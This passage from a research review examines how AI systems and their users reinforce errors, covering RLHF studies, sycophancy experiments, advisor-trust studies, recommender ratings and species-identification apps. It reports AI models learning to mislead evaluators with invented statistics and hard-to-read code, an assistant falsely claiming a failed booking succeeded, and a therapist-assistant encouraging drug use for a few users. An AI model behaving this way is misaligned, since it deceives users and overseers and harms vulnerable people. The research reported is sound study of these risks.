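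The artists were inconsistent despite their experience. The laboratory participants were easier to satisfy, perhaps because they overlooked flaws, but they also worked with simpler objects. Ou and colleagues did not run the system with a perfectly consistent simulated user, so the learning method may have caused some of the failures. Most of the ratings expressed preferences about how much detail to sacrifice, and only obvious defects, such as the broken wheel, are strictly errors.

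### Language models trained on approval

A language model has more ways to exploit its judges, because it can change how it argues as well as which answer it gives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust an assistant so that a preference model scores its answers higher. If the judges reward convincing arguments for wrong answers, the assistant can raise its score by arguing more convincingly without being right more often.

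Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, without instructing the model to deceive. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained two versions of this model, one with a preference model built from Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a preference model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. In the other task, a model wrote programs.

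The researchers had too few human judgements of the programs to train a preference model. In a pilot study, evaluators usually checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts agreed with another's.

Real people then judged answers the model gave before and after training. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. In the programming task, 10 students who knew the programming language well had ten minutes per program.

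| Task and source of the reward | Change in answers that people approved | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for correct answers, accuracy rose, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The training method was the same, which suggests that the flawed judgements were the cause.

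The evaluators' comments show that, after training, the reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, whereas earlier it had sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the evaluators although it passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58 percent and did not fool them.

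Carelessness does not explain the results, because the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers. They shared a limited way of checking answers, not a false belief about the subject. This limitation affects training in much the same way as a misconception, because it makes many people approve the same kinds of wrong answers. The evaluators were not novices. A beginner who can't check answers at all would presumably be easier to mislead, but Wen and colleagues did not compare people with different levels of skill.

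### Simulated users and targeted errors

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined feedback from users rather than paid evaluators, using a language model to play the users. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, and the updated assistant then held the next round of conversations.

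In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and tends to give a thumbs-down if the assistant mentions it. Over the rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, users reveal their opinions when asking about politics, and the assistant learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme opinions. In a third, users tell an assistant acting as a therapist that they want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and reward it for encouraging them.

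The therapy scenario also shows that a small group of users can affect training. The researchers made most of the simulated users reward sound advice and a few reward encouragement. Even when those few were 2 percent of users, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else good advice.

The conversations contained clues to each user's character, so training could reward a different response for each kind of user. The other 98 percent therefore did not prevail, as they would have under a majority vote. If the same thing happened with misconceptions, an assistant might learn to call a hoverfly a wasp only when talking to people who wrote like beginners. Entomologists who tried it out would never see the mistake, and their correct feedback would not remove it.

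The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the assistant's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking scenario, this stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often changed little or not at all, even for the most harmful models.

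These experiments show how a model can respond to exploitable feedback, but they don't measure how many people give such feedback. The researchers acknowledge that one of their scenarios was unrealistic, and they instructed the simulated users to reward bad answers in particular situations. Huang compared simulated and real users in conversations where an assistant was wrong and found that the two can behave quite differently. The therapy scenario involves harmful wishes rather than false beliefs, so its relevance to misconceptions depends on whether beginners give equally clear clues about which answers they will approve.

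### Repeated retraining

The language models in both 2024 studies learned from feedback on their answers. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait would grow if each model learned only from the previous model's output. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or sycophancy, by training it on a small set of examples. They then used its output to train a fresh copy of the original model, used that copy's output to train the next, and so on. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 higher than in the first trained model.

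The traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models learned from documents instead of chat replies, amplification occurred in only 12 of 270 trials. It was also fragile, since superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 examples but almost disappeared with 26. Some of the models with the strongest traits became incoherent. One answered almost entirely in lucky emojis, which any user would notice.

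This stability contrasts with the face network's bias, which grew fivefold in a single round. One likely reason is that the face network always gave its highest-scoring answer, while the language models sampled varied replies. *Data Feedback Loops* gives a theoretical reason to expect models that behave like samplers to be more stable.

Preference training had a different effect. Roe and colleagues assumed that users always preferred the latest model's replies to the original model's, and they kept training the same model from round to round. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, and the replies often stayed coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each round began again from the original model. An operator might therefore limit amplification by periodically retraining from a clean starting point, although an error that most users share would still be in the new data. As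 in the Williams study, no people took part, so the experiment did not test whether real users prefer the latest model's replies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory by comparing the kinds of forecasting questions on which language models and human forecasters tend to err. The models' errors closely matched those that people had made before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data. If forecasters had then picked up the same errors from the models, the correlation should have stayed high or risen, but it fell to −0.28 after the release. The drop is evidence against the models simply passing the bias back to people, but the later questions may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways that changed the pattern of errors.

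## Experiments on whether people adopt a system's errors

A model that has learned a mistake passes it on only if later users accept it. Glickman and Sharot's participants adopted a network's bias, but people might be better at resisting a wrong suggestion about something they can look up. Users might also already hold the false belief, and the risk then is that the system makes them more confident in it.

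### How true examples can strengthen a false belief

An assistant can make someone surer of a false belief without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how, using Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a belief. In the paper's model, a user tells a chatbot a hypothesis and gets an example back. An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true. The user mistakes the sycophantic chatbot's examples for a random sample.

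Suppose half the banded insects in a garden are wasps and half are hoverflies. A beginner thinks it equally likely that all of them are wasps or that only half are. The beginner tells a chatbot "I think they're all wasps" and asks for examples, and the chatbot responds with a photograph of a wasp. A photograph of a randomly chosen insect would always show a wasp if they were all wasps, but only half the time if half were. If the beginner treats the chatbot's photograph as random, it doubles the odds of the wrong hypothesis, and so does each wasp photograph after it.

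| Wasp photographs seen | Beginner's belief that all banded insects are wasps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 5 | 97% |

Every photograph was genuine, and the beginner's arithmetic was correct. The beginner's only mistake was assuming the chatbot had chosen the photographs without regard to the guess. An unbiased chatbot would have included at least one hoverfly among five photographs 97 percent of the time, and a single hoverfly would have ruled out the wrong hypothesis.

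Now suppose 100 beginners start with the same doubts, and 50 of them guess "all" while 50 guess "half". After five photographs, the first 50 are 97 percent sure of the wrong hypothesis. The other 50 see a mixture of insects, because their guess predicts one. On average, they give the wrong hypothesis a 3 percent chance. The average across all 100 is still 50 percent, so the beginners have become far more certain without getting closer to the truth as a group. Batista and Griffiths prove that this average stays the same if people pick their guesses in proportion to how strongly they believe them.

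The argument holds even without wishful thinking by the user, but only if the user is unaware of the selection. Someone who knew that the chatbot would show wasps to anybody who guessed "all" would learn nothing from the photographs and stay at 50 percent.

### A test with a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right. Before the second and third guesses, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even. If someone guessed "numbers that increase by two", 8-10-12 would support the guess, but 2-8-14 would show that it was too narrow.

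| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had about the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, but they became much less confident. With a fifth version, which praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, 11.8 percent found the rule.

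The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on discovery. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant, and the researchers had not preregistered a hypothesis comparing random sequences with the ordinary chatbot. People who saw random sequences were also the most likely to leave without giving a final rating (16.1 percent, compared with 1.8 percent of those who saw confirming ones).

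Participants kept an error of their own and became surer of it. They did not pick it up from the chatbot, because the sequences all fitted the true rule. If an operator had collected their final answers as training data, about 94 percent of those from the ordinary chatbot's users would have been wrong, compared with about 70 percent of those from participants who saw random sequences.

### Advisors that are always wrong

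People might learn to distrust a faulty system by using it repeatedly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The questions were so hard that students in the first experiment did no better than chance. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers had instructed the advisor to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make false claims.

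Over the first four questions, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. The 123 students in the first experiment saw the right answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second did not. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to see the answers or not, and the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent.

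| Experiment and fifth question | Saw the right answers | Switched after an advisor that had always been right | Switched after an advisor that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second: participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third: participant was sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third: participant was sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

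When participants did not see the right answers, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the advisor's influence, as the difference between 38 and 48 percent was not statistically significant. Seeing the answers made people more careful, but many still followed an advisor that had been wrong every time. The figures for unsure participants overstate the advisor's influence, because the researchers estimated that about 40 percent of these participants would have switched by chance. In the third experiment, the corresponding estimate was about 3 percent.

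Participants' trust started high and fell only when they saw that the advisor was wrong. The conversations made them more confident but not more accurate. In the first experiment, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21 to 76 percent, while accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent.

The advisor's arguments had a large effect. In the third experiment, 17 percent of participants who saw only a one-line statement of the advisor's answer switched on the fifth question, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation. Across all four experiments, the advisor succeeded more often when its opening message contained flattery, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they could not show that it was the cause.

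The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Both kinds of advisor were either always right or right half the time on the first four questions, and all 263 people receiving advice saw the answers. On the fifth question, the advisor's claim was false about half the time. When the advisor was the AI, 90 percent of participants switched if it had always been right before, compared with 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51 and 45 percent. A good record therefore gave the AI more influence even when its next answer was wrong. Similarly, an identification app that is right about butterflies could make users more likely to accept its errors about hoverflies.

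These switching rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because an ordinary assistant has no instructions to mislead people. The advisor also contradicted participants on the fifth question, so the results show how people adopt an error they did not already hold. Batista and Griffiths studied how an existing guess is strengthened.

### Bare recommendations and the size of uptake

Many recommendation systems show a label without giving reasons for it. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. DGP stands for "data-generating process", which here means the hidden way the advice is produced. Each of 377 American participants saw 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then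 revise their estimate. The AI was right about 76 percent of the time.

Participants left 78.6 percent of their estimates unchanged. The AI had the most influence when it contradicted a confident estimate. When participants had estimated at most a 10 percent chance that someone was over 21 and the AI disagreed, their average estimate rose from 2.5 to 31.8 percent. When their estimates were closer to 50 percent, a contrary recommendation moved them by only about 8 percentage points. The pattern was similar when the AI was wrong, and telling half the participants how accurate the AI was barely changed the pattern.

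People who already put the chance that a person was over 21 at more than about 62 percent did not, on average, raise their estimate when the AI labeled the person "Over 21". This is evidence against the idea that any agreement from an AI makes people surer. A likely explanation is that a label alone gives people no new reason to believe their guess, whereas Batista and Griffiths's chatbot supplied new examples that seemed to support it. A beginner who is fairly sure that an insect is a wasp may not become surer when an app labels it "wasp", but might if a chatbot lists three more features that wasps have.

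The study also gives a rough estimate of uptake, which simulations have to assume. Participants' accuracy rose from 61.8 to 66.2 percent, about 30 percent of the way to the AI's accuracy. The same rise would occur if people copied the AI on a random 30 percent of the photographs and ignored it on the rest. In the toy model of an identification app, with a steepness of 3 and 55 percent of users wrong at the start, an uptake of 0.3 would raise the share of wrong labels to about 64 percent, compared with 76 percent at an uptake of 0.5. The switching rates that Jones and colleagues found suggest that a persuasive chatbot could push uptake much higher.

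In this study, following the AI made people more accurate, because it was better at the task than almost all of them. If people followed it just as readily on a group of photographs that it usually got wrong, they would adopt its errors.

### Ratings that move towards the system's prediction

A system can affect the feedback it receives even when users have just formed their own opinion. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers raised or lowered the predicted rating shown to users. The paper uses "preference pollution" to mean the prediction's effect on the rating a user gives after watching or listening. When the prediction was one star higher on a five-star scale, users' ratings were about 0.35 stars higher on average.

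The effect appeared with films, television shows, songs and jokes, even when people rated a show they had just watched. One extra star in the displayed prediction also raised the amount people would pay for a song by almost 20 percent, even after they had sampled it. Average ratings from other users had about as much influence as personalized predictions, and showing both had no more effect than showing one.

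None of seven ways of displaying a predicted rating eliminated its influence on users' own ratings, but graphics influenced people less than numbers did when users gave their ratings in stars. Lists of recommended items without predicted ratings had no detectable effect on later ratings. An operator could therefore remove most of this influence by hiding the predicted ratings and still recommend items.

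A simple calculation suggests that preference pollution would not amplify an error by itself. Suppose a system predicts four stars for a film that viewers would otherwise give three. Their ratings would average 3.35 stars. If the system used that average as its next prediction, the next ratings would average about 3.12 stars, and the ones after that about 3.04. The error would fade, though more slowly if the system kept the old ratings in its average. Meanwhile, the operator would overestimate the system's accuracy, because its predictions had moved the ratings closer to them.

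These experiments concern taste rather than fact. Adomavicius and colleagues relate the effect to anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to lean towards a number they saw first. Psychologists have mostly demonstrated anchoring with questions of fact. A label reading "90 percent wasp" could plausibly influence a beginner's answer in a similar way, but the rating experiments did not test this.

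### Evidence that the loop can weaken or reverse

Giving feedback can make people more sceptical of a system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly marked every human face. One group only reported whether each result was correct. The other also fixed the mistakes by deleting and drawing boxes, and believed the system would learn from these corrections.

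In reality, the researchers had prepared all the results in advance, with errors in 18 of the 90 photographs. People who fixed the errors thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than those who only reported them. This was true whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the session. The researchers suggest that the work of fixing the errors made people remember them better.

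A follow-up only partly confirmed this. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested the effect of fixing errors separately from the effect of believing that the system was learning. They reused the 2020 data for two of the four groups and recruited new participants for the others. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who fixed errors were more likely to say that the system had got worse, but their lower estimate of its accuracy was of borderline statistical significance, and the difference in trust was not significant.

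The researchers then ran two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, in which a system classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the words that influenced its decision. Correcting the system had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. In all groups, people thought the system was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80 percent. The researchers think these results differed from the earlier ones because choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a face is either in the picture or not. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the cause remains uncertain.

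These results offer limited reassurance about misconceptions, because the participants could see the errors. The researchers excluded anyone who misjudged too many results, which would remove people who resemble novices in a harder subject. A beginner who believes that all banded insects are wasps would change an app's correct label from "hoverfly" to "wasp". If fixing apparent errors lowers trust, that beginner would trust an accurate app less.

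A system can also push people away from a shared bias. In Allan and colleagues' experiments on gender stereotypes, recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed participants' bias, but seemed to have less influence than recommendations that reinforced them. In a replication with 191 people, participants' choices were 46 percent as biased as the recommendations when the recommendations reinforced stereotypes, and 29 percent as biased when they contradicted them.

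That gap may exaggerate people's resistance to correction. Participants all started with some stereotyping, and the percentages describe only where they ended up. Contrary recommendations had to cancel that bias before they could produce any in the opposite direction, so a gap would appear even if both kinds of advice moved people equally far. In further experiments, GPT-3.5 turned the recommended traits into full descriptions of a person's character, and contrary advice became more persuasive. An operator that wants to correct a misconception may similarly do better with an explanation than with a label alone.

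### When people are most likely to adopt an error

Few studies compare novices and experts directly. The 2020 paper by Honeycutt and colleagues cites earlier work by Nourani, King and Ragan, who found that domain experts were more likely than novices to examine a system's output and rely on it according to its accuracy. This fits An's argument about novices.

Jones and colleagues provide more detailed evidence, although they measured confidence and correctness on each question rather than expertise. They combined conversations from all four experiments and estimated how often the AI advisor would persuade someone who disagreed with it.

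| Participant's first answer | Switched if 50% confident | Switched if 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

People who were both right and confident were the least likely to change their answers, but even they did so more often than not. Confidence did much less to stop people from abandoning a wrong answer. Conversation may therefore change a firmly held misconception more easily than a firmly held correct belief, at least on questions like these, in which people had little personal stake.

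Kovach and colleagues found a similar pattern of belief change in the more accurate and less accurate halves of their participants. This is weak evidence that knowledge makes little difference, because the AI was more accurate than 98 percent of participants had been before they saw its advice. The study compared weaker novices with stronger ones, and hardly any participants could reliably have corrected the AI.

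An outside check on a system's answers gives people a chance to notice errors, but they may not change their opinion of the system after every check. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 percent of cases, the rating did not change.

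Some of this apparent stubbornness is reasonable. If someone expects the AI to be right 80 percent of the time, and that opinion rests on the equivalent of ten earlier trials, one success should raise their estimate only to about 82 percent, and one failure should lower it to about 73 percent. Participants were more likely to change their rating when the result surprised them, and on average their changes were close to the ideal size. Biswas and colleagues also caution that people may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider.

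Outside the laboratory, people often get no such check. They tend to ask assistants about things they do not know, and the effects of bad advice may appear late or have several possible causes. For example, a beginner who asks an assistant to identify a garden insect from a photograph seldom finds out whether the answer was right.

Repeated use is unlikely to reveal a system's errors to people who cannot check its answers. Glickman and Sharot's participants became more biased over 300 trials with a biased network. Reliance did not grow in the same way in the other experiments, but it did not fall either. When they were not shown the right answers, people in Jones and colleagues' second experiment were as easy to persuade after four wrong answers as at the start. Kovach and colleagues saw no change in how people used the AI's advice over 160 photographs. A beginner could therefore use a faulty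 app all summer without learning to doubt what it says about hoverflies.

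## Species identification apps that learn from their users

The whole feedback loop in species identification apps is publicly visible. A species name is right or wrong, and the photograph usually stays online, so an expert can check the name years later. iNaturalist and Pl@ntNet, two of the best-known apps, both train their models on names that users choose, but they use very different rules to combine users' votes.

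### From a suggestion to a training label

When someone uploads a photograph to iNaturalist, a computer vision model suggests a list of names, favouring species that look similar and that people have recorded nearby. The user can pick a name from the list, which is then marked with a small icon, or type one in. Other users then add their own identifications, and a beginner's counts as much as a professor's. As White, Soltis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Quantifying error in occurrence data*, a record becomes "Research Grade" when at least two people have identified it and more than two-thirds of them agree on the species.

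Suppose a beginner accepts "common wasp" as the name for a hoverfly, and a second beginner agrees, making the record Research Grade. If an entomologist then disagrees, agreement falls to exactly two-thirds and the record loses that status. Unless the beginners change their votes, the record needs five correct votes, including the entomologist's, to become Research Grade as a hoverfly. If three beginners had agreed on the wasp, the entomologist's vote alone would not have changed the record's status.

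Beginners supply many of the initial identifications but fewer of the confirmations, because the second vote usually comes from someone who knows more. In January 2022, 92 percent of the site's 2.5 million users only posted their own observations, and most of those who identified other users' finds were experienced.

The names then feed back into the model. loarie (2026) explains in the site's blog post *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* that a species enters the model once it has around 100 photographs and 60 observations. The team updates the model every month or two. The January 2026 version covered 112,613 species and larger groups and used data exported about seven weeks earlier, so a wrong label could affect suggestions within a few months. Corrections also reach the model, and a species can drop out when users fix misidentified records.

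Some of the training labels may never have been confirmed by a second person. A contributor to *Don't use computer vision*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, wrote that the site picks training photographs more or less at random, whether or not they are Research Grade. If it still does, a single beginner's identification can become a training label.

The photographs used to test the model do come from Research Grade records, except for some that show captive or cultivated organisms and would otherwise qualify. In another forum thread, *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, someone involved in the testing explains that the team compares the model's answers with the community's identifications, not an expert standard. The test therefore cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the community share.

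### Users' accounts of the loop

Some iNaturalist users believe they have seen errors create a feedback loop. In *Don't use computer vision*, one user describes how a misidentification leads to a wrong automatic suggestion, which leads to more misidentifications. Users list such cases in a shared "computer vision clean-up wiki" and work through the mislabelled records.

The same user explains that the remedy depends on how many photographs a species has. With fewer than about 100, the model cannot identify the species and suggests something else. The model was labelling one insect as an ant, which belongs to a different order, and the user was collecting more photographs to fix this. With more than 1,000, the site trains on only a selection, so adding good photographs may not help and users have to correct the bad labels.

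*Problems with Computer Vision and new/inexperienced users*, a third thread, argues that a user who accepts a suggestion without knowing the species adds no information, because the model would have made the suggestion anyway. If two such users accept it, the record becomes Research Grade, in effect on the model's suggestion alone. The poster proposed showing the model's answer separately from people's identifications and excluding it from both the Research Grade count and the training data.

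Others objected that many people know the species and pick it from the list to save typing, or because they have forgotten its spelling. The list also offers several names, so choosing the fourth one takes some judgement. The icon shows that a name came from the list, but not whether the user recognized the species. Some also worried that displaying the model's suggestion on every record would make people follow it more.

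One participant suggested estimating the size of the problem by taking the share of identifications that come from the model's list, removing those made by people who knew the species, and then counting the wrong ones that somebody else confirmed. The participant gave no numbers for these steps.

These accounts cover every step of the loop, which few studies do, but they are weak evidence about its cause. If a model and its users keep confusing the same two species, each may have learned the error from the other, or the species may just be hard to tell apart. One participant pointed out that people also struggle to identify many of the species the model gets wrong.

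### Checks on Research Grade records

iNaturalist has repeatedly asked experienced users to recheck random samples of its records. The first round gave the figure in the title of iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct*. A second round, again with a sample of 1,000 records, gave 97 percent for Research Grade and 79 percent for records still awaiting confirmation, iNaturalist reported in February 2024. With 10,000 records in the third round, iNaturalist (2024) found 95 percent again, as did the fourth round, described in iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024).

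Outright errors were rare, with 13 among the 534 Research Grade records in the first round. The checkers placed eight on a different branch of the tree of life and judged three to be more precise than the photograph allowed. The other two combined photographs of unrelated subjects.

The blog that carried loarie's announcement also published the results of a fifth round, held in December 2025. In that round, 91 percent of Research Grade records were correct, 1 percent incorrect and 8 percent uncertain. Most uncertain records were ones that no qualified person had reviewed in time, so the lower percentage of correct records does not show that accuracy had fallen.

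The checkers were not fully independent of the community they were checking. They could see earlier identifications, including one another's, and they qualified through the site's consensus. In the fifth round, a user could check a species after being the first to suggest it on at least three records in the same country, provided the community later agreed. If users in a country shared a misconception about a species, the people who had spread it could qualify to check that species.

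White and colleagues ran a more independent test by identifying plants with a standard regional flora, a book of identification keys, instead of asking other iNaturalist users. They compared 500 Research Grade records from each of ten families of flowering plants in the southeastern United States with photographs of pressed specimens from herbaria, the plant collections of museums and universities.

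| Result | iNaturalist, Research Grade | Herbarium specimens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.3% | 76.3% |
| Impossible to confirm from the images | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Outdated name | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Incorrect | 1.3% | 3.3% |

Professional herbaria contained more errors than iNaturalist, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The comparison is not entirely fair to the herbaria, because an iNaturalist record often has several photographs and a digitized specimen usually has one. The scorers could also see the existing name, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

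The unconfirmed records matter most for the feedback loop. Many were sedges, grass-like plants whose photographs often leave out the parts needed to tell species apart. Users had still agreed on a species for every unconfirmed record. Some may have recognized the plant from experience or its location, but others may have agreed with a plausible suggestion, and the photographs don't show which.

A check of plant records from three national parks in Western Australia also found high accuracy. The 50 experts recruited for it judged 97 percent of Research Grade records to be accurate, according to Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia*. Together, these results make it very unlikely that beginners' mistakes are widespread across the site, but do not rule out a persistent error in a small group of species.

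### Paintbrushes and snails

The wildflower genus *Castilleja*, known as Indian paintbrushes, contains about 200 species, many of which look alike or interbreed. In *Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist*, Bürger and Chory (2024) traced the identification history of 105,218 records that had reached Research Grade. The first identification matched the final one in 53.3 percent of cases when it came from computer vision and 48.5 percent when it did not. Records that began with a computer vision suggestion also reached Research Grade faster, after a median of 3.5 days compared with almost eight for other records.

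The suggestions may well have helped, but these figures cannot establish that. About a fifth of the records had at some point been identified only to genus, which is incomplete rather than wrong. People who typed a name themselves may also have photographed easier or harder plants than people who used the list.

The larger problem is that the final identification is a consensus among users, which can be wrong. Bürger and Chory did not recheck it, and they acknowledge that users sometimes confirm an incorrect first identification. Suppose the model suggests the wrong species of paintbrush for 100 photographs, and later users correct 90 of them and confirm the other ten. The study would count those ten as successes, so the more often users confirmed the model's errors, the more accurate the model would appear.

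Even so, the corrected records show which mistakes people tend to make. Almost 30 percent of the records had the wrong paintbrush species name at some point before reaching Research Grade. The most common mistake was identifying *Castilleja densiflora* as its relative *C. exserta*, and the reverse was much less common. All these mistakes occurred where both species grow, so location could not distinguish them. A botanist would tell them apart by the position of the stigma, the part of the flower that receives pollen.

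The study could count these errors because other users in the community eventually corrected all of them. The errors show that beginners or the model made systematic mistakes. Errors that nobody corrected would not appear in the data.

The best evidence on errors that survive comes from specialists who check every record in their field. Rosa, Cavallari and Salvador (2022), in *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs*, reviewed all 4,983 records of land snails and slugs from Brazil. They reported that users validate the model's misidentifications, which were typically European or North American species. Once enough users had confirmed a wrong name, correcting it became nearly impossible because an expert's vote counted no more than anyone else's.

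Rosa and colleagues warn that, even after the review, their final count of 185 species may include misidentified slugs that their own votes could not correct. One slug, *Sarasinula linguaeformis*, had enough records to rank among the ten most common species, but they left it out of the ranking because telling it from its relatives requires dissection or DNA. Every photographic record of it is therefore open to doubt, even when many people agree on the identification.

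The study did not count how many errors began with the model, and iNaturalist has since changed how it uses location. But it documents both the approval of errors and a barrier to correcting them in the same group of animals. The researchers proposed giving more weight to specialists and letting qualified users restart an identification.

iNaturalist has considered something similar. The writer of iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment update* called the Research Grade threshold "pretty naive" and discussed using each person's past record to set it. The drawback was that users might treat reputation as a game, or be unable to see why one record qualified and another did not.

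### How Pl@ntNet weights its users

Pl@ntNet does give some users more influence. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, describe how it estimates expertise from the number of species a person has correctly identified:

1. Every user starts with a weight of 0.74.
2. For each plant, the algorithm adds up the weights behind each proposed name and picks the name with the highest total.
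3. The record becomes valid if that name has a total weight of at least 2 and at least 70 percent of all the weight cast on the record.
4. The algorithm counts the species on which each user's name agrees with the chosen one. A species in the user's own valid records counts as one, and a species identified only in other people's records counts as a tenth.
5. It turns this count into a new weight and repeats the process until the results settle.

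If *n* is a user's count of species, the weight is:

*w* = *n*<sup>0.5</sup> − *n*<sup>0.2</sup> + 0.74

A newcomer with one species has a weight of 0.74 (1 − 1 + 0.74), while an experienced user with 100 species has a weight of 8.23 (10 − 2.51 + 0.74).

| Species credited to the user | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 8.23 |
| 1,000 | 28.4 |

At eight species, a user's weight passes 2, and that user can make a record valid without anyone else's vote, though others can still overturn it. The name chosen by the user with 100 species remains valid against up to four opposing newcomers. Against five to 11, it still leads, but the record is no longer valid. The newcomers' name takes the lead at 12 votes and becomes valid only at 26. Under iNaturalist's rule, three newcomers would be enough to give their name Research Grade against one expert.

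Counting species also protects experts better than measuring how often they agree with the majority. If beginners outvote a botanist on one grass, the botanist loses at most the credit for that grass and keeps the weight earned on other plants, so the algorithm's next pass may reverse the beginners' decision. The method of Dawid and Skene can end up ignoring an outvoted expert. It also estimates how often each user confuses each pair of species, which would have required about 100 trillion numbers for Pl@ntNet's data.

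The rule can still validate a shared misconception. Three newcomers who agree on a wrong name have a combined weight of 2.23, enough to make that name valid if nobody objects. Each user's weight is also the same for every plant, so someone who has learned 100 garden flowers has as much influence over grasses as a grass specialist with the same count.

### How well the weights work

Lefort and colleagues tested the algorithm on nearly 6.7 million plant records from southwestern Europe, with votes from 823,251 users. Experts could not relabel all of these records, so the researchers identified 98 botanists among the users and treated their existing votes as correct. Together, these botanists had voted on 26,811 of the records.

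| Rule for combining votes | Agreed with the experts | Experts' species recovered where voters disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pl@ntNet's algorithm | 99% | Almost 90% |
| Weights based on agreement with the majority | 98% | 73% |
| Simple majority | 97% | 71% |
| Two-thirds agreement, with at least two votes | 60% | 41% |

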